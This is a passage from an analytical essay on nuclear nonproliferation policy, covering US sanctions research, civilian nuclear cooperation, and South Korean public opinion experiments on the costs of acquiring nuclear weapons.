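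But a low success rate cannot establish Miller's argument, because the count would also be one in six if those 14 governments had never wanted a bomb. He therefore compared which countries started programmes before and after the threat became credible. It became credible in the second half of the 1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish countries for certain steps towards a bomb. If he is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged new programmes much more after these laws than before.

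Miller found this pattern in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel bombed in 2007, is outside his sample but also fits the pattern.

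Sanctions can still work once imposed if a government has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the new laws and did not expect punishment. Iraq and Iran expected American sanctions but faced sanctions from much of the world. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk.

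Researchers disagree even about how to classify the visible cases. In *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, an October 2025 article from Uppsala University, Bekaj puts the success rate of sanctions alone at 20 to 30 percent. He counts South Africa as a success because it eventually gave up its weapons, while Miller records a failure there up to 1982. Bekaj attributes the end of Iraq's programme to military intervention, but Miller attributes it partly to sanctions. With so few cases, one or two such judgements can change the success rate substantially, and neither Bekaj's figure nor Miller's includes the programmes that threats prevented.

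### What else changed in the 1970s

The timing that supports Miller's explanation also supports some rival explanations. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the middle of the decade. In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes that Miller's result holds when Miller accounts for which countries had joined the NPT. But the treaty could also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it, by making sanctions easier to justify. Its effect is hard to separate from that of laws passed six years later, because the treaty was in force without them for only those six years.

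Protection by allies is another rival explanation. Miller measures dependence partly by the presence of American troops, which Lanoszka regards as the best reassurance an ally can have. A country that hosts many American troops may refrain from building a bomb because it fears losing them or because it feels safe, and the statistics would look much the same either way. The change after the mid-1970s supports Miller's explanation, since allies had American troops long before Congress passed the sanctions laws.

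It is harder to establish whether foreign leaders believed the threat. The historian Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, lists exceptions those leaders could hardly have missed. The Carter administration continued fuel shipments to India after a 1978 law should have stopped them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States gave Pakistan military aid and ignored its bomb programme. Lanoszka adds that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is unclear how many other governments learned from those cases. The laws were public, which partly answers Lanoszka's objection but not Sarkar's.

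Julia Macdonald, also in the roundtable, points out that Miller often infers that a threat was credible because the target complied. A government might believe a threat and defy it for domestic reasons, or comply for reasons unrelated to it. Records of what leaders expected before they decided would be better evidence, but Miller's archival sources contain much more about American policy than about foreign leaders' fears.

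Miller concludes that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe objects that both make giving up the bomb more attractive relative to seeking it, so either should work if it is large enough and the target finds it credible. Coe argues that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether they stopped or not. This is convincing in theory, but it is unclear how often a government can offer a reward that it would really withhold if the target kept seeking a bomb.

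### How much the statistics can settle

Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) gives a reason for caution about all such results. Bell tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant causes of proliferation, using three methods. Extreme bounds analysis repeats a calculation with many combinations of other variables to see whether a result survives. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees and can detect complicated relationships that an ordinary regression misses. Few of the variables explained past proliferation strongly, and even fewer improved predictions.

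Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, agree with most of this, including Bell's warning that a weak correlation does not rule out a cause, since researchers may have measured the cause badly. Bell's example is foreign threats, which affect a decision only as leaders perceive them. Solingen and Malnight add that trade as a share of the economy is a poor measure of whether a government wants to join the world market. South Korea's government wanted to from 1964, when the country still traded very little. Their main disagreement with Bell is about method. He values statistical studies because they cover every case, but Solingen and Malnight note that researchers disagree about which cases to include, and they think close comparison of countries can be better at tracing causes.

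The two authors think domestic politics explains more. They argue that governments whose supporters gain from foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both, while governments that rely on nationalists and protected industries have less to lose. They point out that, since the 1970s, decisions to abandon nuclear weapons have tended to accompany decisions to open the economy. Deciding which coalition governs a country takes judgement, though, and a researcher who knows whether the country built a bomb may be swayed by that knowledge. The account also overlaps with Miller's. South Korea and Taiwan opened their economies and depended on the United States, so both theories predict that they would stop their weapons programmes.

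Bell's result weakens any precise estimate of how many nuclear states American policy prevented. Fuhrmann, in Saunders and colleagues, reads Miller's book as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear states without that policy. The detailed evidence supports a smaller claim, that American pressure probably stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and that American protection and threats probably discouraged several other countries, such as West Germany and Japan. Those cases would be enough to explain why fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than the Defense Department forecast, but far too few to explain the shortfall from Kennedy's upper figure. Much of that larger shortfall may be due to the forecast being too high.

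### Doubtful protection and "friendly proliferation"

Guarantees and threats of sanctions both depend on what allies expect from Washington, and those expectations have changed. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, names six friendly countries with some public debate about getting nuclear weapons: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. For decades, the countries suspected of seeking them were usually hostile states such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Dalton attributes the change to growing threats from Russia, China and North Korea, and to doubts about whether the United States would still defend its friends. In South Korea, where polls have long shown public support for a national bomb, President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly in 2023 that the country could build one.

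Some Americans now ask whether their government should allow or even help an ally to build nuclear weapons, a policy known as "friendly proliferation". Donald Trump suggested as a candidate in 2016 that Japanese and South Korean weapons might be inevitable and even useful. Researchers interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities for CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026). Forty said that their colleagues often discussed the idea, and 19 said that opinion had become more favourable over the past five or ten years. Twenty-one, exactly half, opposed it, although the report calls them a majority. Specialists in nuclear weapons were more hostile to the idea than specialists in regional politics or grand strategy.

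Official policy has not followed. Before he joined the Pentagon, Elbridge Colby argued that containing China might sometimes matter more than preventing proliferation. As under secretary of defense, he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe.

Dalton thinks the United States would face a bad choice if an ally built nuclear weapons. It could tolerate the new arsenal and abandon sixty years of policy, or impose the sanctions that US law requires and perhaps lose the ally. Tolerating the arsenal would not keep the United States out of the ally's wars, and a country can keep its nuclear weapons after it stops being an ally. Dalton cites Pakistan's nuclear programme, which the United States tolerated in the 1980s and which later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya.

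The debate could increase demand. An ally that expects Washington to accept its bomb has less reason to fear sanctions. An ally that expects to lose American protection whatever it does has less to lose by defying Washington. Doubt about that protection can therefore make an ally want a bomb and also weaken the threat meant to stop it. It is hard to tell how far this has gone, because public debate is only evidence of attitudes, and governments sometimes encourage such talk to win firmer promises. Dalton takes the talk seriously because it has become so common, but suggests that allies may wait for the 2028 American presidential election before deciding.

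### Sanctions, bombing and Iran

American sanctions alone had little effect on Iran from the 1980s onwards, because Iran had few remaining ties to the United States to lose. After much broader international sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limits on its nuclear programme, verified by inspectors, in return for sanctions relief. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

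Bombing is mainly a supply-side measure because it destroys equipment. It reduces demand only if the government concludes that another attempt would bring another attack. Earlier cases give reason to doubt that governments always draw that conclusion. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, yet ten years later investigators found a secret Iraqi programme that may have been less than a year from a first test. Syria is not known to have tried again after Israel bombed its suspected reactor in 2007, but the civil war that began four years later would have made a new programme very difficult.

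The attacks on Iran may also affect other governments. Dalton warns that any country seeking a bomb would be vulnerable to attack for years, and that this danger might fade only once it had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive a first strike. That should discourage a government that has not started, but it could encourage one that already fears an attack, particularly if that government compares Iran with North Korea, which left the NPT and, in 2006, tested its first bomb.

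Coercion also requires a believable promise to end the punishment if the target gives way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) warned that the United States had become unable to offer meaningful sanctions relief. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed after both sides had broken commitments. A leader who remembers these cases may expect punishment to continue after giving way, and so have much less reason to do it.

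Bekaj therefore wants governments to combine sanctions with rewards such as trade, aid, diplomatic recognition and security guarantees, each tied to a verified step. He argues that sanctions alone can rally a population behind its rulers, while rewards strengthen those inside the country who would gain from a deal. His main example is the 2015 agreement with Iran, which produced verified limits on its nuclear programme, but the United States withdrew less than three years later.

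## Peaceful nuclear technology offered in return for giving up the bomb

One reward of the kind Bekaj recommends is civilian nuclear technology. President Eisenhower proposed sharing it with other countries in 1953, under the name Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use this technology and runs safeguards, which are checks that nobody is using civilian plants or materials for weapons. *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's purpose as giving states less incentive to seek nuclear weapons.

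The NPT turned the offer into a bargain in which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, and Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. That right can extend to enrichment plants, which make reactor fuel from uranium, and to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Both kinds of plant can also produce material for a bomb, so a government can come quite close to building one while claiming to exercise its treaty rights, as Iran has done.

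### A stake in the system, or a head start

The bargain could reduce demand because a supplier can withdraw the benefit. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only twelve that made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require safeguards on what they export. A country that runs on imported fuel therefore risks power shortages if it is caught seeking a bomb.

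Reactors also create a domestic group that could lose out if the country pursued a bomb. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because it might have disrupted their plans to reprocess used fuel.

The case against the bargain is that civilian help makes a bomb easier to build and perhaps more tempting. Fuhrmann's doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), develops an older idea called "technological momentum", in which engineers who learn to handle nuclear materials make progress towards a weapon before any leader has decided to build one. Fuhrmann quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who recalled in 1954 that once he saw how to develop the bomb, "one had to at least make the thing". Civilian programmes also create laboratories and agencies that may later lobby for a weapon, the source of demand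 that Sagan found in India.

Hymans (2011) questions whether civilian nuclear help makes a bomb easier to build, arguing that it may often hamper the growth of developing countries' capacity to make weapons.

### India's test of 1974

Canada's nuclear cooperation with India began in 1955, two years before the IAEA existed. Canada supplied a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water and trained Indian staff. Between 1958 and 1964 India built its own reprocessing plant with equipment bought in the United States and Europe. According to Fuhrmann's thesis, the purchases were easy because few people then worried about an Indian bomb. In 1974 India used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful.

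The aid clearly made the test easier, but it is harder to say whether it also made India want a bomb. Fuhrmann cites the analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, who pointed out in 1978 that the help came before India showed much interest in nuclear explosives, which fits the idea that the aid tempted India. But one of the datasets he uses dates India's weapons programme to 1964, the year India finished the reprocessing plant and China tested its first bomb. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the new capability or the new threat prompted the programme. The domestic explanation also involves the aid, since foreign help had strengthened the nuclear establishment that later pressed Indira Gandhi for a test.

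India never joined the NPT, so its case shows what can happen when suppliers give technology without a binding renunciation or full inspection, and how hard it is to withhold it from a country that has built a bomb. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s and then waived them when other interests seemed more important. In July 2005 President Bush agreed to allow sales of nuclear fuel and reactor components to India. India had waited about thirty years for this trade, and it got it without giving up its weapons. Fuhrmann attributes Bush's decision largely to a wish to balance China.

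### Taiwan's fuel and Sweden's reactors

The threat of losing supplies worked in Taiwan. The government began a nuclear energy programme in the 1970s, shortly after it had started working towards a weapon. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and its new reactors depended on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear work, most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon generate half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up the weapons programme in the late 1970s.

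This is unusually direct evidence, since it records the reasons officials gave each other before they decided. But Miller takes it from a master's thesis. The United States was also threatening to cut aid and withdraw its protection, so the fuel supply was one strong reason among several. Miller calls Taiwan an easy case because it was friendly to the United States.

Sweden became dependent more gradually. Its government started a civilian nuclear programme in the 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. By 1963 the programme's officials had concluded that light water reactors running on enriched American uranium made more financial sense than the type they had planned, which would have suited a weapons programme better. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage that choice, and Sweden had to accept American inspections to buy it. The historian Thomas Jonter, quoted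 by Miller, concludes that Sweden came to depend on American technology "despite contrary intentions". Swedish leaders had other reasons to give up the bomb, but cheap fuel made the peaceful option more attractive long before anyone had to threaten to cut off the supply.

### Fuhrmann's agreements

Researchers who have compared many cases disagree about the overall effect. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help are more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also face a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood.

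According to the thesis, Fuhrmann counted all the agreements that entitled each country to receive nuclear technology, materials or knowledge in each year. He then estimated how this total affected the time until the country started a weapons programme, accounting for its wealth, industry, rivalries, military disputes, alliances, trade and form of government. A country left the analysis once it started a programme, so later help could not distort the result.

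The number of agreements a country signed is a rough measure of the help it received, though. Luxembourg signed 63, compared with India's 39, but never began building a power reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a plant.

The more serious problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. In the second part of the thesis, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers favour their allies and countries that share an enemy with them. States already seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to receive help, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely. A country that a supplier wants to strengthen against a common enemy may well have its own reasons to want a bomb. Fuhrmann accounts for open rivalries and recent disputes, but not for private fears or an interest in weapons that predated the official start of a programme.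 Some of the correlation could therefore come from the suppliers' choices.

This finding also suggests that suppliers did not apply the bargain very faithfully over the half-century as a whole. If renouncing weapons made a government less likely to receive help, the promise of help gave it little reason to renounce them.

Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Miller summarises their result as a link between IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle (the production and treatment of reactor fuel) and a greater likelihood of proliferation. This is awkward for the agency, which is supposed to make weapons less attractive. But the aid may not be what causes proliferation, because governments request it, and one already curious about weapons has more reason to ask for help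 with the fuel cycle than with, say, medical uses of radiation.

### Miller's reactors

Miller looked at power reactors rather than agreements and counted 28 countries that built or inherited them and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries did pursue weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. The energy programme came first in only five of these, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor when it began pursuing weapons. Scholars dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

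The table gives his main comparisons. A country counts as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction.

| | Energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |
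| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |

Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which may explain why the first row seems to support Fuhrmann. Once Miller accounts for these differences, an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 percent, while basic industrial capacity multiplies them by about seven. He ran nine versions of the analysis. Energy programmes went with slightly lower odds of seeking a bomb in seven of them, and he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

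These results offer limited reassurance because they rest on so few cases. The 0.51 percent in the first row represents four weapons programmes in 780 country-years, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. Miller acknowledges this but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, not large and uncertain.

He attributes the weak link to two political obstacles. Suppliers can punish a country with reactors more severely, as in Taiwan, and foreign governments watch such a country more closely. The last two rows of the table only partly support the second point. American analysts' assessments were correct about 37 percent of the time when a country had an energy programme and 33 percent when it did not. Accuracy therefore differed little, and the main difference was that reactors made the analysts suspicious instead of complacent. Their suspicion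 can still restrain the government being watched. These figures come from 60 declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

A government determined to have a bomb can also avoid this scrutiny by not having an energy programme. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built reactors in secret. If the most determined governments avoid civilian power, energy programmes will look safe in the statistics even though they have prevented little proliferation. Miller therefore concludes that stopping a country from building power reactors may just push it towards a secret programme.

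France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. Miller points out that the threat of punishment was weak in each case. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the weapons programme.

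### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of aid. Training and small research projects pass on knowledge that a supplier can't take back, and the recipient loses little if the next project is withheld. A fleet of power reactors also brings knowledge, but it makes the country depend on fuel, parts and foreign credit for decades. Miller suggests this is one reason cooperation agreements and IAEA aid may encourage proliferation while energy programmes don't. The explanation is plausible and fits Sweden and Taiwan, but nobody has tested it by comparing similar countries that received different types of aid.

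The terms of the aid also changed. *Supply to Deny* argues that suppliers learned the risks from India's test, and that most of them then made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. From case studies of governments' decisions on whether to join, it concludes that offers of technology were effective in persuading them, above all to join the NPT. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. Fuhrmann's data combine aid given under these rules with aid from the 1950s and 1960s, when conditions were much looser. The period cannot explain everything, however, because Miller also finds no significant effect of energy programmes when he looks only at the years after 1968.

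If a government never wanted a bomb, its signature is little evidence that the offer worked. Inspections can also fail to detect secret work. Fuhrmann reports in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that Iran, a treaty member, ran secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992 using a research reactor that the United States had supplied for civilian use.

Overall, the evidence supports a limited version of the bargain. Civilian technology can restrain a government that needs continuing supplies, if the suppliers inspect its facilities and are willing to stop deliveries. When suppliers provide the technology early and without such conditions, as in India, it mostly adds to the country's ability to build a bomb. Even when the bargain succeeds, the country often keeps that ability. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons,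 15 of which had energy programmes. Countries with such facilities could build a bomb relatively quickly if they changed their minds.

Suppliers could try to prevent this by asking customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing as well as weapons. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes a revival of such proposals, including an American model agreement known as the "Gold Standard". Fuhrmann favours such a requirement. Miller opposes requiring a public promise because customers can turn to Russia, which asks for none, and the United States then loses the influence that comes with supplying them. By 2017 American companies had won only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide.

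The Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought that rewarding countries for giving up these technologies was promising for newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but not for Japan or South Korea, whose nuclear industries were already mature. It also warned of moral hazard, since countries with no interest in enrichment would have a reason to feign interest if suppliers offered rewards for giving it up.

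## South Korea: telling the public what a bomb would cost

Most South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Building them could bring sanctions, an attack or the loss of American troops. Several researchers have told people about these dangers and then asked whether they still wanted the bomb. This makes South Korea one of the few places where researchers have directly tested risk education about nuclear weapons, although the tests measure stated opinions rather than government decisions.

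South Korea gave up a nuclear weapons programme under American pressure in the 1970s, but the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, has found majority support for a national bomb in every poll it has taken on the question since 2010, according to its *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). Cha (2024), in *Eyes Wide Open*, collected 55 polls by various organisations from 2010 to 2023, in which support averaged 59 percent before North Korea's sixth nuclear test in September 2017 and 61 percent after it. The exact wording of the question seems to make little difference, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Longitudinal Attitudes in South Korea on Nuclear Proliferation*.

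But The Diplomat's *Beyond the Surveys* (2024) points out that the best-known polls leave out the costs of a bomb, so they cannot show whether supporters have accepted those costs or have never thought about them.

### Experiments that named the costs

Kyung Suk Lee (2024), in *South Korean Cost Sensitivity and Support for Nuclear Weapons*, reports a survey experiment from December 2020. Lee described a future South Korean weapons programme and gave randomly chosen groups different accounts of its consequences. Among people who read that there would be no economic or human costs, 73.4 percent supported the bomb. Support was 25.1 points lower among those who read about the economic costs of sanctions, 19.4 points lower among those who read about the human costs of a preventive strike, and 29.6 points lower among those who read about both. Lee based the economic loss on South Korea's 1997 financial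 crisis, using an estimate of about $25 billion.

Together, the two effects reduced support by less than the 44.5 points they add up to separately, so many of the people put off by sanctions are probably also put off by the prospect of an attack. About 44 percent supported the bomb despite both. Lee suspects that foreign hostility made some of them rally behind their country, but the experiment could not test this.

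Because people were assigned to groups at random, the information very likely caused these differences. But the comparison group was told that a bomb would have no bad consequences, which no honest information campaign would say. A campaign would reach people who had heard nothing either way. Asan's ordinary poll in 2020, a rough guide to their views, found 69.3 percent support. Compared with that figure, the economic warning would still have reduced support by about 21 points. Support in the comparison group was only slightly higher, at 73.4 percent, which suggests that few people have the consequences in mind when they answer an ordinary poll.

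*Nonproliferation Information and Attitude Change* (2022) describes an experiment that was closer to a real campaign, because it tested information only on people who already favoured a bomb. Each participant received one of seven kinds of information, chosen at random. Information about economic sanctions substantially changed both their opinions and the choices they made in the study. Warnings about military punishment, moral condemnation, the loss of nuclear technology or opposition from experts had only limited effects. The limited effect of warning about military punishment conflicts with Lee's result for preventive strikes, perhaps because Lee spelled out the human toll while this experiment presented military punishment as conditional.

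In a later study, Lee asked 1,785 respondents whether they would support nuclear armament if personal income fell by 25 percent, a figure taken from Pakistan's experience. Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports that support was 57.8 percent for a loss lasting six months, 53.3 percent for up to four years, 47.7 percent for more than six years and 37 percent for a permanent loss. People were therefore responding to the size of the cost, not just to the mention of one.

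### Polls that ask twice

Pollsters have used a simpler method. They ask people whether they want South Korea to have a bomb, name a drawback and ask again. When the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state-funded research institute, did this in the spring of 2023, support fell from 60.2 percent to about 36 or 37 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang, 2025) found much smaller falls in Asan's poll of March 2025. *Thinking Nuclear*, a 2022 Chicago Council on Global Affairs report by Dalton, Friedhoff and Kim, found that only 11 percent of supporters changed their view.

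The table collects most of these results. Its last column gives the fall in support as a share of the original supporters, which is how the Chicago Council's figure is expressed. For Lee's experiment, the first figure is support in the group that did not read about any costs.

| Survey | Cost named | Support without the cost | Support with it | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2020 | Economic | 73.4% | 48.3% | 34% |
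| Lee, 2020 | Human | 73.4% | 54.0% | 26% |
| Lee, 2020 | Both | 73.4% | 43.8% | 40% |
| KINU, 2023 | Six possible crises | 60.2% | 36–37% | about 39% |
| Asan, 2025 | Sanctions | 76.2% | 68.1% | 11% |
| Asan, 2025 | American troops leave | 76.2% | 59.2% | 22% |
| Asan, 2025 | Weapons sites and tests at home | 76.2% | 57.2% | 25% |
| Asan, 2026 | Sanctions | 80.0% | 63.0% | 21% |
| Asan, 2026 | American troops leave | 80.0% | 52.2% | 35% |
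| Asan, 2026 | Weapons sites and tests at home | 80.0% | 54.1% | 32% |

Asan's fall of 8.1 points in 2025 matches the Chicago Council's 11 percent. Lee and KINU found effects three or four times as large, and it is unclear why.

The vagueness of Asan's question probably explains much of it. Asan told respondents only that a weapons programme "could lead to international sanctions", not how severe they would be or whom they would affect. Lee described the costs in much more detail. Lee and Kang also conclude that tangible costs matter more than abstract ones. Their best evidence concerns American tactical nuclear weapons, which the United States withdrew from South Korea in 1991. In 2025, 66.3 percent of respondents wanted them back, but only 39.7 percent did if the weapons would be based in their own city or province.

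The Asan comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vividness, because the consequences it compares also differ in kind. Many South Koreans may care more about American troops than about sanctions. When KINU asked people to choose between keeping the troops and having a bomb, 49.5 percent chose the troops and 33.8 percent the bomb. A better test would describe the same sanctions vaguely to one group and in detail to another.

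KINU also raised six dangers instead of one: sanctions, the end of the American alliance, worse security threats, the expense of the programme, environmental damage and the loss of the country's peaceful image. More than 60 percent of respondents agreed that these could happen, and 79.1 percent agreed about the environment. Going through such a list may put some pressure on respondents to say that the bomb isn't worth it. Asking the same person twice can also distort the result in either direction, because some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, while others take the second question as a hint to change it. Lee avoided both problems by comparing separate groups.

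### A record 80 percent

The surveys also come from different years, and the perceived threat changed between them. Lee and Kang argued in 2025 that growing fear of North Korea and declining trust in the United States had made support for a bomb more resilient. They cited similar polls in which support fell after economic sanctions were mentioned, by 23.5 points in 2023 and 15.9 in 2024.

Asan's next poll, in February 2026, weakens that argument. Overall support for a bomb reached a record 80 percent, but support was lower than a year earlier whenever the question mentioned a negative consequence, such as sanctions. Some of this drop is due to people who answered "don't know", since the 2025 figures include no undecided respondents. But mentioning a consequence also raised opposition more than it had in 2025. For sanctions, the increase was 13 points, compared with 8 the year before.

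The same poll raises a problem for the theory that an ally's protection reduces demand for nuclear weapons. The share of South Koreans who believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them rose by 10 points, to 59.1 percent, but support for a national bomb rose too. Dalton and colleagues had already found more support for a bomb among people with greater trust in the American commitment. One possible reason is that people fear an ally too ready to use nuclear weapons. Sukin proposed this explanation for South Korea in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020), before her British experiment. The lower support for a bomb that would drive out American troops suggests a less paradoxical explanation, that people who trust the alliance may want a bomb in addition to it and be less willing to give up the alliance to get one.

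Some South Koreans may also want a bomb for status. In Lee's later study, 61.8 percent supported a bomb when the survey described it as a way to join the "nuclear club" of armed states, compared with 52.6 percent when it was described as a way to counter North Korea without help. *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, in The Korea Times, reports an August 2026 Gallup Korea poll in which 58 percent of people who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war still supported nuclear armament. Warnings about sanctions might still persuade people who want a bomb for status, but a stronger American guarantee would do little to change their minds.

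Overall support in the Gallup poll was 65 percent, with 30 percent opposed. That was 15 points below Asan's figure six months earlier, even though the poll came after President Trump had cut back joint military exercises without South Korea's agreement (Goddard, 2026, *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms*). We cannot conclude that support fell by that much, because different pollsters often get different results.

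### What the experts think

People who know more about the consequences of building a bomb might want one less. Cha's survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies allows a rough check. Between January and March 2024, Cha asked 1,094 South Korean officials, legislators, academics, think tank researchers and business leaders whether their country should acquire nuclear weapons. Of the 175 who answered, 34 percent said yes and 66 percent said no or were unsure. Among those who said no, 43 percent gave sanctions and the loss of international standing as their main reason, more than chose damage to the American alliance or an arms race.

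The 34 percent is close to the public support that remained after KINU's six crises, or after Lee's permanent loss of income. This fits the idea that experts and the public differ mainly in what they know about the costs. But the experts also differ from the public in other ways. Over 79 percent had a doctorate and 82 percent were men, and Cha found many of them through his own contacts and his think tank's mailing list. The response rate was 16 percent, so the sample may not represent experts either. But a 2023 survey by the Korean Association of International Studies, cited in *Breaking Bad* (Cha 2026), also found that most academics, 62 percent, were opposed.

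About half of the experts who did not support a bomb said they would change their minds if the American commitment wavered, for instance if troops left. Cha therefore predicted that support would grow dramatically if Donald Trump returned to office with policies like troop withdrawal. Trump returned in January 2025, but a second survey by the same think tank, which ended that October, found 75 percent of South Korean experts opposed or unsure, up from 66 percent. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports this result and the researchers' view that a Japanese bomb might change South Korean opinion more than a reduction in American troops would.

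The second survey does not refute Cha's prediction, because the United States had not withdrawn its troops and did not cut joint exercises until after the survey closed. But it does show that people's answers about a hypothetical crisis are a poor guide to how they react to a real change of government in Washington. The same caution applies to people who tell pollsters they would give up the bomb to avoid sanctions.

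### Whether the effects last

Lee's respondents and the people in the repeated-question polls answered soon after reading about the costs, so their answers don't show what they would think a month later. Changes in national opinion offer only indirect evidence. KINU's figure for support, measured before its interviewers mentioned any costs, fell from 69 percent in 2022 to 60.2 percent in 2023, which the institute attributed partly to the start of an active public debate about a national bomb. Polls by the East Asia Institute, reported in Korea Daily, show a similar fall, from 69.6 to 58.5 percent, but support was back at 71.4 percent by August 2024. If the debate had taught people about the costs, either they forgot or other worries mattered more to them.

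A real campaign would also meet opposition, which the experiments left out. Lee's scenario assumed that the United States would punish South Korea, but Lee acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether it would. An American president could waive the sanctions that US law requires, and Washington could oppose sanctions at the United Nations. Supporters of a bomb would point this out. If the United States came to accept "friendly proliferation", the warning that worked best in both experiments would no longer be true.

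### Whether opinion has affected policy

More than fifteen years of majority support have not led South Korea to build a bomb. South Korean public opinion may have influenced American policy more. In April 2023, three months after President Yoon's remark about a national bomb, he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. It created a group in which the two governments consult on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The Diplomat attributes the agreement to concern about proliferation after Yoon's remark and polls showing majority support. Cha agrees that American officials wanted to keep South Korea from considering its own arsenal, but thinks that a few much-quoted polls had exaggerated the danger.

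Yoon's remark and North Korea's growing arsenal might have produced the same agreement without the polls, so the polls' effect is unclear. If the polls did help, a South Korean government that wants firmer American protection has a reason not to teach voters about the downsides of getting a bomb.

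## Warnings that made others want the weapon

The warnings that put South Koreans off a nuclear bomb described what their country would lose by building one. A warning about how powerful a weapon is, or about who else may be building it, can have the opposite effect. In 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb persuaded President Roosevelt to support uranium research. In 1999, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept worrying about them.

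### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists soon realised that this might make a bomb possible, but the US Army and Navy gave them no money. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, then persuaded Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt.

In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2 August 1939), Einstein told President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" were conceivable and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He suggested a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, who needed uranium ore and money. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Germany were repeating American experiments.

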